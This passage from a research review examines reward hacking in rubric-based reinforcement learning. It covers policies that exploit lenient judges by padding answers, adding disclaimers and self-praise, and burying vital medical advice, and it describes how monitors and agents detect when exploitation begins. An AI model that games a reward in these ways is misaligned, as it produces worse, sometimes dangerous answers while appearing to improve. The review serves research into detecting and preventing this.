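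This measures progress only if the policy writes good answers when it can see the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this in the two runs with the weak training judge by having the reference panel grade answers written with the rubric in view. These answers scored 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science across checkpoints, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The base model already scored 0.75 and 0.65 when it could see the rubric, so the target was good from the start and stayed good throughout training.

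It also makes sense that the signal would stall when a policy begins to exploit the judge. A policy given the rubric will usually try to meet each criterion in full. If it has learned from a lenient judge to merely mention each point, its answers without the rubric stop moving toward those it would write with the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise steeply at first and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's score peaked much earlier. In the medical run with the weak judge, the gap came closest to zero at step 250, where the panel's score also peaked, and the HealthBench score peaked at step 200.

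A margin of 100 steps is still about a fifth of a run, but the panel's score changed little around its peak, so even a poorly timed stop did little harm. In the medical runs with the weak judge at three model sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, while choosing it by the training score lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap would be more useful in runs like Yang and colleagues' science runs, where quality fell steeply after the peak, but nobody has yet reported testing it there.

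Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, yet the gap stopped closing under the weak judge. If length alone were closing the gap, it should have closed further under the weak judge than under the strong one.

The measure cannot detect an incomplete rubric, because the rubric defines the measure's target. If a rubric has no criterion against padding or false claims, the answers the policy writes when given the rubric may well be padded or partly false. As the policy's ordinary answers become more like these, the gap moves toward zero, which counts as progress on this measure. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet model judges without the rubric usually preferred the base model. The instructions tell the policy to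 remain truthful and safe even if a criterion would require otherwise, but they don't supply the missing criteria. The policy also receives the criteria without their weights, so in the chest-pain example it would have no indication that the emergency call matters more than advice about healthy habits.

### Choosing a checkpoint uses up the score

Once a developer has used an independent score to choose a checkpoint, that score is no longer an independent estimate of the checkpoint's quality. For example, *Autorubric* reports a gain of 0.039 (p = 0.032) on its validation prompts at step 25 of a training run, which the researchers chose because it scored highest of ten checkpoints on those same prompts. The paper states that the p-value does not account for this selection and that there was no separate test set.

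The selection effect may be large. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. Some of that error comes from the base model's score, which is the same in all ten comparisons. If half of the variance comes from the checkpoint's own answers and these errors are independent, the best of ten equally good checkpoints would appear about 0.018 better than the average one by luck alone, which is nearly half of the reported gain. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share some errors, so the true figure is likely smaller.

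If each of ten checkpoints has a 3.2% chance of producing a result this good by luck, the chance that at least one does is at most 32%. Ten checkpoints are few enough for this upper limit to be useful. But developers usually use the same validation score to make many other decisions, such as which rubric to use, how fast to train and which judge to use. Twenty yes-or-no decisions can lead to about a million different final models, and each decision depends on the results of earlier ones.

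*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, addresses this general problem. A holdout is data set aside for checking results. If an analyst tests many models on it and reports only the best, that result depends on chance features of the holdout. Their solution, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the data. In *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting*, Feldman (2015) describes its two main ideas as revealing no information about the holdout data and adding a little noise to the results. For each question, the algorithm compares the answer from the training data with the answer from the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ, it returns a noisy version of the holdout answer and deducts from a fixed budget.

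This makes a holdout last longer, but not forever. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a 2018 paper, the number of questions that $n$ examples can support grows exponentially with $n$ if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to $n$, or to $n^2$ with the reusable holdout. These growth rates don't determine how many checkpoints a tester can safely compare on 300 prompts, but they do show why it helps to fix the checkpoints and the selection rule before training starts.

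The theory also protects only against scores inflated by chance in the choice of examples. A judge that overrates some habit does so on both the training and held-out prompts, so the two averages will agree and the algorithm will not detect the error. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score from this judge favours the checkpoints that the judge overrates most.

A final test therefore needs new prompts and, if possible, a judge or experts who had no influence on the choice of checkpoint. Goel and colleagues came close to this. They used Claude's grades on a validation set to guide development and the choice of step 100, and the experts compared the chosen policy with the base model only once, at the end, on goals from a separate test set. If the experts had preferred the base model and the team had then tried step 80, a second comparison on the same goals would have been part of choosing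 the checkpoint, and a final test would have needed new goals.

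## Experiments that test why the scores diverge

Scoring a series of checkpoints can show when the training score and an independent score diverge, but not why. At least five faults could produce the same divergence. The answers may have become too long. The judge may credit points that the answers don't make. The rubric may lack a criterion that matters, or may include it but let easy points outweigh it in the total score. The prompts and rubrics may also be poor training data for any method. Each fault needs a different fix, so a developer who guesses wrong can waste a whole training run.

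To find out why the scores diverge, an experimenter has to change one part of training and leave the rest alone, because something that changes along with the scores may not be the cause. In Lin's experiment with examination questions, longer answers to the same question scored higher under all six judges, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Claude Sonnet 5's answers ran to about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's to about 230, but the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. The longer answer to a question usually covered more of the criteria, and Lin concludes that the judges rewarded this coverage rather than length.

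### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they choose the fault themselves. One judge grades each answer on its rubric as usual, which gives a "clean" score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and returns $b=1$ if it finds it and 0 if not. The policy trains on

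$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the feature earned half as much as a perfect answer. The four features were specific words (such as "empower"), a warm or blessing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight runs.

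They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers containing the feature were both high. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never discovered the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus on HealthBench, probably because it rarely used the rewarded tone or format on those tasks.

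| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| HealthBench, specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

The odds ratio compares answers with a clean score above 0.5 to the rest. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in the better answers. Within each set of tasks, a lower ratio went with a later onset. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, so a feature that already accompanies good answers spreads with them. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that the most dangerous biases look like part of doing the task well. The size of the bonus also affected the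 onset. For specific words on HealthBench, the onset moved from step 91 to step 133 when $\alpha$ was 0.3, and to step 70 when it was 1.

Without a planted feature, training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, and ended at 44.4 with the bonus for words and 43.2 with the bonus for tone. A biased judge can therefore reduce the gain from training or leave the policy with a lower score than it started with.

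The known onsets can also be used to score detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early answers with late ones, using the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores from a run but not the clean scores. The better of its two versions missed the onset by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the habit spread so slowly that the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. General coding agents given the same logs missed by 33 to 70 steps on average, and a simpler monitor that judged sampled answers one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

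All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent was better at identifying when the problem arose than what it was. In the HealthBench run with planted words, it cited the planted phrase, "feel free", but labelled the problem as growing length.

"Clean" here means only that nobody added a bias. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges, so any weakness it already had remains in the clean score. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out smaller biases. CHERRL shows that a judge's bias is enough to make the scores diverge, but it does not show how much of the divergence in an ordinary run comes from the judge.

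### Rubrics that mostly reward adding

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics causes the scores to diverge, because judges without the rubric preferred the base model even to the policy trained with the strong judge. Most of the weight in RubricHub's medical rubrics is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. The table shows how often the base model and the final policy from the strong-judge run met these "presence-based" criteria and the "absence-based" ones, which require an answer to be free of errors or unwanted material.

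| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Specific claims | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Limits on content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

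Presence-based criteria account for nearly all of the 13.5-point rise in the total ($0.902\times14.9=13.4$). If the policy had lost 20 points on the absence-based criteria instead of 2, the total would have been less than 2 points lower. The largest gain was on disclaimers, which a policy can append to almost any medical answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether answers that met more presence-based criteria were also longer and had more errors. Pooling answers from all prompts would be misleading, because harder prompts lead to both lower rubric scores and more errors. Suppose that during training, the answer to an easy prompt goes from meeting 60% of criteria with one error to 80% with two, while the answer to a hard prompt goes from 20% with four errors to 40% with five. Errors increase with the score on each prompt, but across all four answers, higher scores tend to go with fewer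 errors.

Their solution is to subtract from each value the prompt's own average over all checkpoints,

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t}=x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_i$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the value for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$. What remains is the change on each prompt during training. Measured this way, the share of presence-based criteria met had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length, 0.44 with the number of factual claims and 0.20 with the number of incorrect claims. Its correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was about zero. The policy seems to have made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable. Absence-based criteria had no correlation with length.

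Mahmoud and colleagues rightly call this evidence correlational. Subtracting a prompt's average controls for the prompt's difficulty but not for training time, and two quantities that both rise from checkpoint to checkpoint will correlate even if neither affects the other. The analysis also can't show whether the policy wrote more in order to meet criteria or met more criteria because it wrote more. They name experiments that would help, such as changing the weights of the two classes or adding criteria against specific faults.

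### Changing the sum and keeping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests instead that the scores may diverge because the rubric uses a weighted sum, which lets a policy miss the decision that matters and make up the points on other criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a sum ignores the dependencies between criteria. For example, an answer could earn credit for the right dose of the wrong drug.

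To test the idea, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorted each medical rubric into two to five groups and left the wording of every criterion unchanged. A group earns its weight only if the answer satisfies everything in it. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, the reward is

$$\tilde{R}=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

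If the chest-pain rubric grouped the emergency call with the three explanatory criteria, for a combined weight of 14, and left healthy habits alone with a weight of 2, the long answer's score would drop from 11/16 to 2/16. Adding the emergency call to the long answer would then gain 14/16 instead of 5/16. But the short answer's score would drop from 5/16 to 0. No grouping of these five criteria could rank the short answer above the long one, because the long answer satisfies every group that doesn't contain the call. Grouping therefore helps only if the policy sometimes writes the long answer with the call included.

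The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Each trained score is an average over three seeds, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. "Appropriateness" is again the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, and "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's longer lists. The KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the base model, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Answer length, characters |
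|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
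| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 66.3 | not comparable | not reported |

**Grouping** recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum lost, about a third. The lowest of its three seeds (31.9) beat the highest of the weighted sum's (28.4). The share recovered depends on the judge. It is 41% by GPT-5.6 Luna's scores and half by Doubao-lite's. The sum is therefore a cause of the loss, but three things can explain why changing it recovers only part. The reward still adds up the groups, so a policy can offset a low score in one with a high score in another. No criterion forbids padding, and the answers remained more than three times as long as the base model's. The training judge, Doubao-mini, was the same in every run, so whatever it wrongly credits may have contributed to all of these scores.

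**The holistic score** recovered slightly more. The judge reads the whole checklist and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This is a less clean test than grouping because the judge can also mark an answer down for faults that aren't on the checklist. The holistic score may therefore have added some missing criteria as well as replacing the sum.

**Length** alone explains little of the difference between these policies. Halving the limit barely changed the score, but the answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's, and the one weighted-sum policy that stayed near the original length scored 49.3. The experiment shows that cutting very long answers to long ones doesn't help, but length may still be harmful. Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports a rubric-trained health model whose answers shrank from 683 tokens to 364, though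 it cautions that shorter answers can still contain shortcuts.

**Reweighting the criteria** had no benefit. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and gave a small negative weight to criteria that ask for needless tests. In the chest-pain example, tripling the weight of the emergency criterion would put the short answer ahead, 15/26 to 11/26. Reweighting may have failed in practice because the long answers often do contain the vital advice somewhere. If a judge gives credit for advice to call 911 that appears after 2,000 characters, it will do so whatever the criterion's weight.

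The results for **the KL penalty** are harder to interpret. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning. That is mostly fair, but the policy trained with the strong penalty kept a third of the coverage gain with only a sixth of the loss in appropriateness. It also beat the policy trained with the weaker penalty on both measures.

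**Fine-tuning** used example answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, and ended above the base model. The collection's prompts and rubrics therefore don't inevitably cause the loss. Picking the best of six answers optimises the rubric score only mildly, and at that strength the rubrics did no visible harm. But fine-tuning changes both the method and the source of the answers, so this experiment can't separate their effects. On MedQA, a medical exam benchmark without rubrics, the fine-tuned model fell from 65.2 to 59.5, a larger drop than under the weighted sum.

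### Editing answers before training

If the reward encourages a bad habit, the incentive should be visible before training starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by editing the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and comparing the reward before and after each edit. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | Holistic score |
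|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase shows how much the reward changes when the substance of an answer stays the same. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points (95% interval 5.9 to 8.7), far more than paraphrasing did. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points. An answer could therefore lose its key recommendation, add the name of a disease or drug, and score higher than before.

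Grouping removed the benefit of naming an item, which fits the higher appropriateness after training. It did not make the key advice any more valuable, since deleting that advice still lowered the score by less than a point. The improvement therefore probably came from weaker incentives to add material, not from better protection of the main decision. The drop may be small partly because the base model's answers already fail many groups, so deleting the advice removes no credit there. The holistic judge deducted 4.5 points for a needless test, although according to the paper no criterion forbids one. This supports the suspicion that holistic judges apply standards from outside the rubric.

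A developer can run this test in an afternoon without training anything, but it measures only the incentives at the start of training. After a few hundred steps, the policy writes quite different answers, and the same edits might change the reward by more or less than before.

### Why science and writing differ

The researchers repeated the edits in the other three fields. They also measured how much credit an answer earned for correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for. The last column is the change after training on the four general criteria of focus and fit.

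| Field | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Science criteria often require a worked step, such as deriving a threshold energy, and naming the concept doesn't satisfy them. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science cases, compared with 37 in medicine. A science policy has to add real content to gain points, and it evidently did, since its answers became more complete and less focused. Grouping mainly removes the reward for naming things, which was already small in science, so it helped little there. Of a loss of about 11 points, grouping recovered 2.6 in the one seed tested, and holistic scoring recovered between 0.5 and 3.2.

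The paper's own method, ProRubric, recovered 7.5. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. The rewriting seems to matter in science, so the sum can't be the only problem. The science rubrics also differ in form, with 7.5 criteria per question instead of about 30 and with some negative weights. Four fields are too few to tell whether the subject or the form of the rubric makes the difference.

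The editing test would have predicted a loss in writing, because unrequested material gained almost as many points there as in medicine. Instead, the score rose by 16 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle on a reason but suggests that writing policies may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it. A simpler possibility is that the base model had more room to improve in writing, where its starting score of 38.9 was the lowest of the four fields. Another is that a request for a story or a report usually leaves more room for added text than a question about a fever does. Neither of these simpler explanations has been tested, and the edits clearly do not reliably predict results across fields.

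### How far the two explanations are compatible

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents the sum as an alternative to the missing criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues blame, and says that the medical criteria are not at fault. Its own results suggest that both are. The fixed criterion about scope and fit that the researchers added to every rubric in one experiment helped about as much as grouping did. They also combined it with other ways of scoring:

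| Scoring method | Appropriateness without the added criterion | Appropriateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The two repairs appear to fix different faults, because their combined effect is nearly the sum of their separate effects. Adding the criterion alone gained 8.2 points, holistic scoring alone gained 10.7, and the two together gained 18.1, about two-thirds of the loss. If they fixed the same fault, using both would help little more than using one. The test overstates the benefit of the added criterion, which closely resembles the physicians' own, but this doesn't explain why holistic scoring still helps once the criterion is in place.

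The added criterion mostly penalizes extra material. The training judge marked 54% of the base model's answers as failing it. Adding terms from the rubric to the answers raised that figure to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. So the criterion provides roughly the penalty for adding material that Mahmoud and colleagues say the rubrics lack. The most likely explanation for the diverging scores is that presence-based criteria offer many easy points, and summing them lets a policy collect those points one at a time.

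Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried a repair on nearly the same set-up as Mahmoud and colleagues. They split each answer into sentences and calculate its precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting some criterion. The reward combines this with the ordinary rubric score $S$:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,S}{\beta^2P+S}$$

Under the new reward, a high rubric score can't make up for very low precision, or the reverse. (This $\beta$ sets the balance between the two and is unrelated to the KL penalty.) GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the base model on 10.6% of RubricHub's medical test prompts with the ordinary reward and on 68.0% with the new one, at a similar rubric score and with much shorter answers. The judge's instructions covered correctness and conciseness, which the new reward targets directly, so some of this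 gain was to be expected. Ryu and colleagues report that the preference also held under other judge prompts.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a penalty for unnecessary material can reverse the result. It doesn't decide between the two explanations, because the new reward both adds a requirement and stops treating it as one more item in a sum. The new reward also wouldn't fix every rubric. If every sentence in both chest-pain answers is correct and relevant to a criterion, both have a precision of 1. With $\beta=1$, the long, dangerous answer then still outscores the short one, 0.81 to 0.48.

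Errors by the judge make it harder to tell how much each cause contributes to the divergence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on a summed reward is its weight multiplied by its "gain", the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet the criterion and for answers that don't. Suppose a careless judge credits the emergency call in 95% of the answers that contain it and in 75% of those that don't. The gain is 0.2, so a weight of 5 has the effect of a weight of 1. If the same judge credits healthy habits in 95% of the answers that mention them and in 5% of those that don't, their weight of 2 has the effect of 1.8, and this trivial criterion affects the reward more than the vital emergency call does.

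A lenient judge can therefore make sensible weights behave like bad ones. The grouping experiments kept the training judge fixed, and neither CHERRL nor Mahmoud and colleagues varied how the verdicts were combined. An experiment that varied both the judge and the method of combining verdicts, with the same prompts and criteria, would show how much of the loss attributed to summing the verdicts disappears under a more accurate judge.
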